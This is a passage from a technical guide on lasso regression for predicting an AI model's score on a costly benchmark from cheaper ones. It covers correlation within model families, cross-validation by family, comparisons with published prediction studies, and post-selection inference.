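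Adding more models from the same families helps little, and adding new families would help much more. If the same five developers each released ten models, the 50 models would provide about as much information as 9.4 independent ones, and no number of additional models from those developers would raise that figure above 10.4.

Economists call the factor in brackets the Moulton factor, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) sets out its assumptions. Families must be the same size, every pair of siblings must be equally correlated, and models from different families must be unrelated. In addition, ρₓ is the correlation between siblings' benchmark scores after removing what the other predictors explain. If siblings score alike mainly because they have similar overall capability, and another predictor already measures that, ρₓ could fall from 0.8 to, say, 0.3. The factor would then be 1.36, and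 the 15 models would provide as much information as about 11 independent ones.

This factor differs from the better-known one for an average. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives the formula for an average as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which leaves out the predictor's correlation. Using that formula here would give the team a factor of 2.2, equivalent to only 6.8 independent models.

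The team also cannot estimate the residual correlation well from five families. Suppose it knew the 15 residuals exactly and estimated their within-family correlation as 0.6. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.94, so with ρₓ at 0.8, the table could carry as much information as anywhere from 6 to 13 independent models. In practice the team has only fitted residuals, which are even less informative.

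Most theory for the lasso with dependent data concerns time series. *High-dimensional Linear Regression for Dependent Observations with Application to Nowcasting* (2017), for example, studies when the lasso recovers the correct signs despite correlation over time. *Sparsity considerations for dependent observations* (2011) uses a short simulation to illustrate that the lasso should perform about as well with weakly dependent data as with independent data.

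These results are only partly reassuring for score matrices. In the usual time-series setting, dependence fades as observations get further apart, so a longer series keeps adding information, but models from the same family stay correlated however many of them there are. *Model selection for high-dimensional linear regression with dependent observations* (2019) also warns that highly correlated predictors can easily violate an assumption behind some of the error bounds, and benchmarks are highly correlated.

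A simulation in *Lasso Guarantees for β-Mixing Heavy Tailed Time Series* (2017) is closer to a table with near-duplicate models. Each row has a set probability of being an exact copy of the previous row, and the paper tests probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. The error in the lasso's coefficients rises with that probability. At 0.8, a table of 15 rows would contain about four distinct rows on average.

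### Evidence from AI models

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* tests how well scores on five benchmarks predict the rest for a model family left out of the fitting. In one table, the models are text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and a family is the set of models published by one organisation. Across ten held-out families, the share of variance explained ranges from 0.318 for jinaai's models to 0.868 for minishlab's. The average is 0.621, compared with 0.767 when the held-out models are chosen at random. The selected benchmarks barely change when a family is left out, so the drop comes mainly from the new family being different.

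Some of the variation between families may also come from the measure itself, which divides squared error by the squared distance of the scores from the training average. A family with scores close to that average can do badly even when the errors are small.

Explained variance was lower for held-out families than for random models in eight of the paper's 11 score matrices. The largest drop was on HELM Lite, a general suite of language tests, where it fell from 0.719 to 0.382. It was higher in the other three, though only negligibly in one. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, and the two averages weight models differently. On MMLU, the drop was only 0.020, but some models stayed in the training data because their names do not show their base model, so the test understates the drop for an unseen family there.

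Research on individual questions shows which models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

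They then used regression to explain why some pairs of models agreed more often than others. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points.

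In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They compared only models from different developers, so that distillation and continued training of one model would not distort the result. Grouping models by developer may therefore miss some of the dependence among the strongest models.

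Other studies of top models find high correlations that matter less for a lasso. Song, Lu and colleagues tested leading models from four developers on realistic research tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025). In chemistry and physics, every pair of models had accuracies that correlated above 0.8 across task types. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Such correlations can arise simply because some tasks are hard for every model. In a score matrix, standardising each benchmark removes difficulty that affects all models equally.

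None of these studies measures the residual correlation in the formula. Two models can miss the same questions on every benchmark and still have unrelated residuals on the target, so the value of 0.6 is only an illustration.

### Release date

Models released around the same time also resemble one another, even across families, because developers adopt new training methods at similar times and agent tools improve for everyone. If the 40 benchmarks do not capture these changes, models from the same period will have similar residuals.

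A shared trend can also make unrelated benchmarks look related. If two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.7 with release date and no other connection, their correlation with each other is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The lasso could then select a benchmark only because scores on both it and the target have risen over time.

Zhu measured how much of the first (general) factor in the 96-row leaderboard table follows release date. A logistic curve in release date explains 50.5% of the factor's variance, and a straight line explains 47.7%. Zhu then regressed each benchmark on release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

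That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. Keeping one row per base model removed only seven rows, leaving 89, but increased the estimated fall to 24.1 points, so the choice of rows can matter a good deal.

Zhu acknowledges that adjusting for date discards newer models' real improvements in data, algorithms and training, along with any effect of the date itself. If newer models do well on the target because they are better at coding, the adjustment could hide the effect the team wants to find. Without the adjustment, though, the effect of coding ability would be hard to separate from the effect of anything else that improved over the same period.

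The team can add release date to the regression as an unpenalized predictor, which has the same effect as removing a straight-line trend from the target and every benchmark before running the lasso. Whether it should depends on the purpose. Advice to the training staff is more convincing if the lasso selects the same benchmark with and without date. The trend may help predict the sixteenth model's score, but the team would have to extrapolate it to a new model. If each family's models came out together, the trend is also estimated from only five dates.

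### Remedies and what they need

The table compares several ways of handling model families, using the same correlations of 0.8 and 0.6. For each, it shows how many independent models would estimate a single benchmark's coefficient equally well. For simplicity, it ignores the precision lost by estimating an overall intercept.

| Approach | Equivalent independent models | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
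| Keep all 15 models as they are | 7.7 | A higher penalty level |
| Keep one model per family | 5.0 | Known families |
| Average each family | 5.9 | Known families |
| Give each family its own intercept | 5.0 | Known families and real differences between siblings |
| Whiten the scores | 10.9 | Known residual correlations |

Using **one row per family** is the simplest approach and works well when the rows are near-duplicates, such as several settings of one model. When the models differ more, it discards useful information, and it would leave the team with only five rows.

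**Family effects** give each family its own intercept, so the regression compares siblings only with one another. This removes any residual that a whole family shares, even if the analyst doesn't know its size. It also removes the benchmarks' information about differences between families. When the correlation between siblings is 0.8, only 20% of a benchmark's variance remains, and score error makes up a larger share of it, as it does after removing the general factor. The team also cannot predict the target for a model from a new family, because that family's intercept is unknown.

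**Whitening** transforms the scores so that the residuals become uncorrelated. If V is the correlation matrix of the residuals, the lasso minimises

(1/2n)(y − ŷ)ᵀV⁻¹(y − ŷ) + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where y and ŷ are the columns of actual and predicted target scores. When every pair of siblings has the same residual correlation, this amounts to subtracting a fixed fraction of each family's average from its scores, on the target and on every benchmark. The fraction is

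1 − √((1 − ρₑ)/(1 + (m − 1)ρₑ))

Whitening subtracts a fraction of the family mean from each model's values. The fraction is zero when residuals are independent and 0.57 for three siblings with a residual correlation of 0.6. As the correlation approaches 1, the fraction also approaches 1, which is equivalent to including family effects. Whitening does best in the table because it uses differences both within and between families and weights each correctly.

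But whitening with the wrong correlation can be worse than not whitening at all. If the residuals were independent, whitening them with a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the information from 15 models' worth to 7.8. The team's confidence interval for the correlation, 0.07 to 0.94, is so wide that a mistake of this kind could easily happen.

**A mixed-model lasso** estimates the correlation from the data. It treats each family's shared residual as a random draw from a normal distribution and estimates the variance of these draws together with the penalised coefficients. Schelldorfer, Bühlmann and van de Geer developed the method in *Estimation for High-Dimensional Linear Mixed-Effects Models Using ℓ1-Penalization* (2010).

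*Fixed effects Selection in high dimensional Linear Mixed Models* (Rohart, San-Cristobal and Laurent, 2013) presents a faster algorithm that also works when predictors outnumber cases. It shows that the earlier theory applies to this algorithm when the variances of the family effects and the remaining residuals are known. With 15 models, the speed doesn't matter, but the variance between families is hard to estimate because there are only five families.

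**Methods from evolutionary biology** allow for some relatives being closer than others. Related species inherit traits from common ancestors, so biologists cannot treat them as independent. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, replaced species' traits with differences between neighbouring branches of the evolutionary tree. If traits drift randomly along the branches, these differences are independent after scaling by branch length. Applied to a score matrix, this approach would give two models trained from the same late checkpoint a higher residual correlation than two that share only an early one.

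*A Penalized Likelihood Framework for High-Dimensional Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* (Clavel, Aristide and Morlon, 2019) extends such methods to data with more traits than species. Its penalty stabilises the estimated covariances between traits but does not select predictors. To get a short list of benchmarks, a team would instead use the tree to construct V, whiten the scores and run the lasso.

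### When the family tree is unknown

Building a tree of AI models would require information that developers often keep private, including base models, training data and teacher models. The result would also not be a true tree, since one model can learn from several others. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, and grouping by developer would have put them in separate families.

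Evaluators can look for such relationships in models' outputs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, then removed the part that response length and character frequencies could explain. On all ten benchmarks tested, model pairs with less similar responses were less likely to choose the same wrong answers. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average correlation between this dissimilarity and shared wrong answers was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12.

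The correlation is too weak to fill in V, but the measure could help identify pairs to examine more closely. The team could then repeat the lasso with the suspicious families merged, and should be wary of any benchmark that the lasso selects under only one plausible grouping.

The check for chance correlations, which shuffles target scores among models, also needs to account for families. When families are the same size, the analyst can move each family's target scores together to another family, then shuffle them among the siblings there. This preserves the similarity between siblings' scores and gives a fairer estimate of how large chance correlations can be. When testing predictions, the analyst should likewise hold out whole families.

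## Choosing the penalty and testing on unseen models

A regression on 40 benchmarks can fit 15 models almost perfectly whatever their target scores are, so the team has to hold out some models to estimate how well its lasso will predict a new one. How the team holds them out determines what the resulting error measures.

### Which models to hold out

The right split depends on what kind of model the team wants to predict next. If the sixteenth model will be a new sibling in one of the five families, leaving out one model at a time is a fair test, because the new model will have siblings in the training data too. If it will come from a new developer, the team should leave out a whole family at a time. If it will be newer and stronger than the other 15, the team should fit on older models and predict newer ones.

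A split by release date leaves few predictions to check. If the five families came out one after another, the team could use the first three to predict the fourth, then the first four to predict the fifth. That gives six held-out predictions, compared with 15 when the team holds out each family in turn.

Every step that uses the scores has to use only the training data of each split, including standardising, filling gaps, removing a general factor, selecting benchmarks and choosing the penalty level. Selecting benchmarks on all 15 models and cross-validating only the final regression is a serious mistake. Among 40 unrelated benchmarks, the best one typically has a correlation of about 0.60 with the target by chance. If the team picks that benchmark first and then leaves out one model at a time, the squared error will be about a quarter lower than that of predicting the mean, even though the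 benchmark would not help predict the target for new models.

### Nested cross-validation on the team's table

The lowest ordinary cross-validation error is too optimistic an estimate of the error on new models, because it is the smallest of several noisy estimates. Suppose five penalty levels have the same true error, each estimate has a standard error of 20% of that error, and any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5. The lowest of the five will then be about 16% too low on average.

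Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the penalty level in an inner loop and measuring the error in an outer loop. For the team's five families, A to E, it works as follows.

1. Set family A aside, which leaves 12 models in four families.
2. For each of, say, 20 penalty levels, leave out one of the four families, standardise the scores using the other nine models, fit the lasso and predict the three missing models. Do this for all four families and average the squared errors.
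3. Take the penalty level with the lowest average, standardise and refit on all 12 models, and predict the three models in family A.
4. Repeat the whole process with B, C, D and E set aside.

This takes 405 lasso fits, which a laptop can do in seconds. Each of the 15 models now has a prediction from a regression that used neither the model nor its siblings. The team then runs steps 2 and 3 once more on all 15 models to predict the sixteenth.

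The nested error measures the whole procedure, including the tuning, rather than any single regression, because the five outer rounds may choose different penalty levels and benchmarks. It also tends to be slightly pessimistic, because the final regression is fitted to 15 models, while the regressions tested in the outer rounds were each fitted to 12.

The inner loop compares 20 penalty levels on only 12 models, so the level it selects can be close to arbitrary. If the selected level varies widely between rounds, the team can instead fix the penalty in advance near the noise threshold, although this requires guessing the residual standard deviation.

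### Two baselines

The simplest baseline predicts the training models' average target score for every held-out model. A common measure of the lasso's accuracy is one minus the ratio of its squared error to the baseline's. This measure is negative when the lasso does worse than the baseline, which happens easily with 15 models.

A stronger baseline averages the 40 standardised benchmarks into one column and fits a ridge regression on that column alone. If the benchmarks predict the target mainly through a general factor, this baseline should beat the lasso, as averaging all 40 benchmarks beat using any three in the earlier example. If the lasso only matches the baseline, it may still save money because it needs fewer benchmarks, but its predictions are not evidence that the selected benchmarks have a special connection to the target.

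### How noisy the held-out error is

Suppose the root mean squared error over the 15 held-out predictions is 5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true figure runs from 3.7 to 7.7 points. If siblings always had the same error, there would be only five independent errors, and the interval would run from 3.1 to 12.3 points. The team's case is somewhere between these two. Both intervals are a little too narrow, because the five outer rounds share most of their training data.

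Comparing two methods on the same models is more precise than measuring either one alone, since a model that is hard to predict raises the error of both. Conclusions from five families are still weak. If the lasso and the average-score ridge were equally good, one of them would win in all five by chance about one time in 16.

The team should therefore report the error for each family alongside both baselines' errors, and give an interval for the overall error. An average also doesn't show how much reliability varies between individual predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate the reliability of each predicted score partly from how much different predictors disagree. The team could do a rough version of this by comparing its five outer regressions' predictions for the sixteenth model.

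### The lasso in PACE

The problem in the PACE study is close to the team's. Song and colleagues predict scores on four agentic benchmarks: GAIA (research questions that require web browsing), SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (software bugs with screenshots or diagrams) and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug). Their 19 cheaper benchmarks contain nearly 60,000 questions, and the score matrix they analyse has 44,238 columns and 14 rows.

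To score each question separately, PACE calculates two numbers:

- **Relevance** is the absolute rank correlation between the models' results on the question and their target scores.
- **Leverage** measures how strongly the question contributes to the main components of the whole question matrix, without using the target.

PACE uses two lists that together contain 100 questions. One has the questions with the highest relevance, and the other has those with the highest product of relevance and leverage. PACE makes a prediction from each list and takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

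Song and colleagues also account for noise in the target scores by resampling each target benchmark's tasks 300 times and fitting the regression to all the resampled scores together. This lowers the average error from 4.57 to 3.80 percentage points and raises the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.66 to 0.81.

The table compares PACE with a lasso and a ridge regression, first on the 14 models used for fitting and then with one model left out at a time. Each figure is an average over the four targets.

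| Method | Error on fitted models | Error on left-out models | Rank correlation, fitted | Rank correlation, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 2.88 | 3.80 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Ridge | 0.82 | 5.16 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Lasso | 0.51 | 5.69 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The ranking by error reverses completely when the test uses unseen models, and the lasso's error rises elevenfold. On SWE-bench Verified, the lasso reproduces all 14 scores to two decimal places, but its rank correlation for left-out models is only 0.15.

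The ridge baseline also selects questions. It keeps the 100 with the largest coefficients and refits on those, so its results do not show how well ridge regression on all the questions would perform.

Song and colleagues also report the average error at each penalty level.

| Penalty level | Lasso error | Lasso rank correlation | Ridge error | Ridge rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5.83 | 0.44 | 8.83 | 0.72 |
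| 0.0001 | 5.84 | 0.41 | 7.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 5.85 | 0.40 | 6.11 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 6.63 | 0.28 | 5.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 7.49 | 0.00 | 5.18 | 0.75 |
| Best for each target | 5.69 | 0.46 | 5.16 | 0.76 |

At a penalty of 0.1, the lasso has probably dropped every question, because a question scored from 0 to 1 is unlikely to have a covariance with the target as large as 0.1. If so, its error of 7.49 points is the error from predicting the average of the other 13 models. The tuned lasso reduces that error by about a quarter, and PACE reduces it by about half.

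The ridge error was still falling at the highest penalty tested, which was the best setting for three of the four targets. A stronger penalty might have lowered the error further, so the gap between ridge and PACE could be smaller than the table shows.

The last row is also slightly too favourable to both baselines, because Song and colleagues choose each penalty level using the same left-out error they report. The effect is probably small, since using a single penalty level for all four targets would raise the lasso's error only from 5.69 to 5.83. PACE may benefit from the same problem, because they also tune the sizes and weights of its two lists on held-out models and describe no inner loop.

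Leaving out one model at a time is also a lenient test here, because 11 of the 14 models share a developer with at least one other. For example, when the test model is Claude Opus 4.6, the training data still includes Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results are therefore better evidence about a new version from a developer already in the data than about a new developer's first model.

The study gives no error bars. If the errors are roughly normal, an average of 14 absolute errors has a standard error of about 20% of its value, or 1.2 points for PACE's error of 5.77 on GAIA. Small differences between settings are therefore weak evidence. Song and colleagues suggest that PACE starts to overfit when it uses 500 questions instead of 400, but its average error rises only from 3.30 to 3.44. The evidence that PACE beats the lasso is stronger, because PACE has the lower error on all four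 targets. Ridge beats the lasso on three of the four, by as little as 0.11 points.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that 14 models are few compared with the 100 selected questions. They warn that the weights on individual questions may be unreliable and recommend treating them as "aggregate signals". They also expect larger errors for models with a substantially different architecture or training method, and advise periodically adding newer models to the training data.

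### Predicting human ratings from four models

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) worked with even fewer models. They used 160 benchmark scores for each of four Llama 2 Chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters) to predict 55 human ratings. The ratings came from more than 2,000 annotators, who compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5.

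They fitted a linear regression without a lasso penalty on three models and predicted the ratings of the fourth. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit three models exactly, and standard software returns the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge approaches the same solution as its penalty falls to zero. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings.

This tests whether the method can predict another size of the same model. Most of the benchmark scores and ratings rise together across the four models, so a regression on size alone might have predicted the ratings about as well. Predicting the 13- or 34-billion-parameter model also means interpolating between a smaller and a larger version.

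Four models are too few to learn much from the correlations either. For two unrelated, normally distributed scores, the correlation across four models is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so one unrelated pair in ten has a correlation above 0.9 in size. With four models, the table of correlations between benchmarks and ratings can never have more than three non-zero components, whatever the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues find three and interpret them as underlying dimensions of performance, but that number could reflect how few models they had.

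They caution that the small sample may limit how far the results generalise, and they avoid drawing strong conclusions about individual benchmarks from the coefficients.

### Selecting questions within one benchmark

Larger studies of the lasso on evaluation data address the easier problem of predicting a benchmark's total score from a selection of its own questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 83 to 448 models per benchmark. Each method may use each new model's answers to only 50 questions.

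In one test, each method is fit on a random 75% of the models and used to predict the scores of the rest. In the other, each is fit on the weaker half of the models and used to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
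| Ridge on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Ridge on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, the lasso has lower error than a plain average but higher error than ridge regression on randomly chosen questions. Searching through 10,000 random sets of questions improves ridge only slightly, which suggests that fitting a regression matters more than choosing the questions carefully. For stronger models, the lasso has the largest error of all 11 methods.

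This failure happens partly because a question that every weaker model gets wrong has no variation in the training data, so the regression gives it no weight. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are like this, and a new model solves half of them. Those answers add 15 percentage points to its true score, but the regression can't estimate that gain from the weaker models.

The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting, is more robust because it starts from the new model's average on the 50 random questions. It uses a ridge regression on the other models' answers to estimate whether the remaining questions are easier or harder for this model, and adjusts the average accordingly. If the regression is uninformative, the estimate stays close to the plain average. The method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models, though by only 13%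 on average.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao also include a lasso among their baselines in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They fit each method on between 5 and 52 models or model settings, depending on the experiment. They choose ridge penalties by cross-validation within the training models, test on separate models, and keep all settings of a model on the same side of each split.

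Their preferred method selects questions that are informative about the total score but not about one another, then fits a kernel ridge regression. With 30 training models, it beats the lasso and the other baselines on benchmarks that mark answers as right or wrong. The lasso is handicapped because the questions it selects, though informative, overlap heavily. It also can't select more questions than there are training models. A 5% selection from MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions would contain about 600, but a lasso fitted on 30 models can use only 30.

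The advantage of kernel ridge shrinks with fewer models per selected question. With very few training models, a method that picks questions representative of the whole benchmark had lower errors. The team has fewer models than benchmarks, so kernel ridge may not have an advantage there.

Bowyer and colleagues also test on models that differ from the training models. Their tables for these tests omit the lasso but show how accurate their preferred method is. The figures below are root mean squared errors in percentage points, using 10% of the questions and 30 training models.

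| Test models | Kernel ridge on selected questions | Average of random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training models | 1.93 | 3.54 |
| Strongest 30%, training on the weakest 70% | 8.58 | 3.84 |
| Strongest 30%, training on the weakest 50% | 11.36 | 3.82 |

Holding out a whole model family increased the error far less. On six of the seven benchmarks, the error was 1.90 for randomly chosen test models and 1.92 for models from a family absent from the training data, although the 95% margin widened from about 0.05 to 0.18. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, by contrast, holding out a family reduced the explained variance in eight of 11 score matrices.

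The difference between the two problems may explain this. Within a benchmark, the total score is by definition the average of the question scores, so the relationship is the same for every model family. Every question has the same small true coefficient, so the true relationship is not sparse, and a short list of questions only compresses the full set. Across benchmarks, the relationship between, for example, mathematics and software engineering scores depends on how developers train their models and can differ between families.

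Predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its results on others also has no safe fallback. Within a benchmark, the average score on 50 random questions estimates the full score, however unusual the model is, but 50 mathematics questions do not estimate a software-engineering score. PACE selects individual questions, but its problem is the harder one because it uses them to predict scores on different benchmarks.

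*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats both problems as prediction from incomplete collections of model responses, and tests how well missing benchmark scores can be recovered with groups of only 10 models. Using the same method for both does not make their errors comparable, so a low error in within-benchmark studies does not predict the error the team will get.

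In the studies that include both methods, the lasso predicts no better than regressions with a ridge penalty, and usually worse. These studies also agree that predictions are most reliable for models similar to those used for fitting. Their agreement about stronger models is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bowyer and colleagues reuse leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues processed.

If the sixteenth model scores well above the other 15 on most of the cheap benchmarks, the team's cross-validated error is a weak guide to how well the regression will predict that model's score on the expensive test. The team could then estimate the score by running the model on a random sample of the test's tasks. With 50 tasks and a true score of 50%, the standard error would be about 7 points. That is large, but it does not depend on the new model resembling the old ones.

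## Deciding which selected benchmarks can be named

A lasso can predict well even when a report should not name the benchmarks it selected. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* is a useful test case because it aims to identify "core capabilities and attributes that yield high-quality" reward models. Its elastic net selected MBPP+ and HumanEval+ (coding), ToxiGen (safety), IFEval (instruction-following) and the number of parameters.

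The study covers 40 models from ten publishers. The 35 candidate predictors are 33 benchmarks, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Finding five true predictors among 35 takes about 40 models according to Wainwright's formula for the lasso, but the formula assumes that the benchmarks are uncorrelated and the models are independent. Eleven of the 40 models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and three are successive training stages of one model, Tulu 3. The candidates include two leaderboard averages, as well as HumanEval and MBPP, the tests from which the two selected coding benchmarks were built.

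Before naming the five selected benchmarks, a reader would want at least a limit on how many were selected by chance. Cross-validation does not provide one, but several other statistical methods are designed to.

### Why ordinary p-values fail

Refitting least squares on the selected benchmarks does not give valid p-values. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013) explain in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* that the predictors that survive selection tend to be the ones that look significant in this particular data. Among 40 independent benchmarks with no connection to the target, at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 in 87% of tables.

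A coefficient's meaning also depends on which other benchmarks are in the regression. With forty benchmarks, there are about 22 trillion possible coefficients, one for each benchmark in each set that contains it, and the lasso determines which few the team looks at.

The reward-model study tests each benchmark's correlation with the target separately, before any selection. It counts correlations above 0.316 as significant, and most benchmarks pass. A general factor would also make most benchmarks pass, so this test gives no reason to single out the five selected benchmarks.

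A valid alternative is to split the data, select benchmarks on one part, and calculate p-values on the other. If the team keeps each model family in one part, it could select on nine models and test on six. With six models, a regression with three benchmarks and an intercept would have only two degrees of freedom, and a coefficient would have to be 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level.

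### False selections in ideal data

The lasso can select irrelevant predictors even when the real effects are strong and the predictors are uncorrelated. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent predictors, 200 of which had real effects, each with a coefficient four times the standard deviation of the noise. Ranking the predictors by their least-squares coefficients put all 200 first. But as the penalty fell, the lasso selected only about 32 of them, on average, before its first false one. By the time it had selected all 200, about 15% of its selections were false.

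Su and colleagues trace this to shrinkage. When the lasso shrinks the true coefficients, it leaves part of each true effect unexplained. This remainder acts like extra noise, which irrelevant predictors can match by chance, so the problem persists even when the target contains no noise. Their theory applies to very large tables in which a fixed share of the predictors matters, so it gives no error rate for 15 models. It is consistent with Wainwright's result, because perfect selection remains possible when the share of candidates that are true predictors approaches zero.

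### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, repeat the selection on random halves of the data and keep the predictors that come back most often. For the team, the steps could be:

1. Draw seven of the 15 models at random.
2. Lower the penalty until four benchmarks have entered the lasso, and record them.
3. Repeat this 100 times.
4. Name the benchmarks that appear in at least 75% of the runs.

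If each run records q benchmarks and the cutoff is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

q²/((2π − 1)p)

For the team, the bound is 16/(0.5 × 40) = 0.8, which is a weak guarantee for a list that can have at most five names. Recording one benchmark per run lowers the bound to 0.05, but then only one benchmark can pass the cutoff. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough for every true predictor to enter, but a larger q raises the bound.

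The bigger problem is that each run uses only seven models, which raises the noise threshold from 0.70σ to 1.03σ. With so few models, the largest chance correlation between the outcome and any of 40 independent benchmarks is typically 0.84. Even an important benchmark may miss the cutoff, so an empty list would be weak evidence that no benchmark matters.

The bound also assumes that the irrelevant benchmarks are exchangeable, which means roughly that the lasso is equally likely to select any of them. Benchmarks that all correlate equally meet this condition. Benchmarks that load differently on a general factor do not, because the lasso favours those with high loadings.

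Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove the exchangeability assumption by drawing the subsamples in pairs that do not overlap. The team would split 14 of its models into two groups of seven each time, and the bound of 0.8 would still hold. With 50 pairs and a mild assumption about the shape of the selection frequencies, the bound falls to about 0.41.

However, the bound covers benchmarks that the lasso would select from seven models at most 10% of the time, whether or not they are irrelevant. It does not cover irrelevant benchmarks that the lasso selects often, such as a composite index or a precise measure of overall capability, which are the most likely false selections in a score matrix.

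Both versions assume that the models are independent. A random seven of the team's 15 models will include at least one member of any given family 88% of the time, so the runs give more similar results than runs on fresh data would. Drawing two whole families at a time avoids this, but there are only ten ways to do it.

Stability selection can still improve on a single fit. Meinshausen and Bühlmann used measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples and shuffled all but six of the genes across samples, so the shuffled ones could not matter. A lasso tuned by cross-validation kept 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes chosen by stability selection were all unshuffled. A variant that also varies each gene's penalty at random chose all six unshuffled genes before any shuffled one. The theory for this variant does not need the irrepresentable condition, but it assumes at least seven relevant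 predictors. Finding seven relevant benchmarks among 40 would take 57 models by Wainwright's formula.

The team can copy the shuffling check with almost no extra work. It would apply the same row shuffle to, say, 35 benchmarks, which preserves their correlations with one another, and count how many of them it would name using the procedure.

Analysts sometimes report stability as a single number. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* uses an index that is 1 when a method selects the same set every time and 0 when every candidate is equally likely to be selected. Bowyer and colleagues apply it to questions within a benchmark and find their preferred method more stable than its competitors across random seeds and training data. For whole benchmarks, the selection frequency of each one is more useful, because the index doesn't show which benchmarks are selected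 consistently. Suppose that the lasso selects four of 40 benchmarks per run, always including the same two and choosing the others at random. The index is about 0.47, even though two of the benchmarks are selected every time.

### The debiased lasso

The debiased lasso estimates all 40 coefficients, so its p-values don't depend on which benchmarks the lasso happened to select. The analyst first fits a lasso to the target. For each benchmark j, a second lasso then predicts that benchmark from the other 39, leaving residuals zᵢⱼ. The corrected coefficient is

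bⱼ = β̂ⱼ + Σᵢ zᵢⱼ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / Σᵢ zᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

where β̂ⱼ is the lasso coefficient. The added term undoes most of the shrinkage, using only the part of benchmark j that the others do not predict. In a large enough table, bⱼ is approximately normal around the true coefficient, and the analyst can calculate an ordinary interval and correct for having tested 40 benchmarks.

For this approximation to work, k log p/√n must be small. For the team it is 0.95 with one true predictor and 2.9 with three. Reducing it to 0.1 with one true predictor would take about 1,360 models. Even if the approximation held with 15 models, the intervals would be wide. When every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.79, the other 39 leave only about 22% of each benchmark's variance unexplained. The 95% interval would then extend about 1.1σ on either side of the estimate, or 1.8σ after correcting for 40 tests.

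Debiasing also estimates the coefficient in a true sparse regression on all the benchmarks, and no such regression exists if the signal comes from a general factor. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) says it is unclear how to adapt debiasing to coefficients that an analyst chooses after seeing the selection.

### Intervals that allow for selection

Lee and colleagues target the coefficients in the regression that the lasso selected, and adjust the confidence intervals to account for that selection. Their method has four steps.

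1. Fix the penalty level without using the target scores, fit the lasso, and note the selected benchmarks and the signs of their coefficients.
2. Work out which other target scores would have produced the same selection and signs. These scores satisfy a set of linear inequalities.
3. For each selected benchmark, use the inequalities to find the range in which its least-squares coefficient could have fallen, with the rest of the data held fixed.
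4. Keep every true value for which the observed coefficient would not be extreme, in a normal distribution cut off at the ends of that range.

Among all tables where the lasso makes this selection, 95% of the intervals contain the coefficient being estimated. This coverage is exact even with 15 models if the residuals are normal and independent with known variance. Choosing the penalty level by ordinary cross-validation invalidates the first step, because cross-validation uses the target scores.

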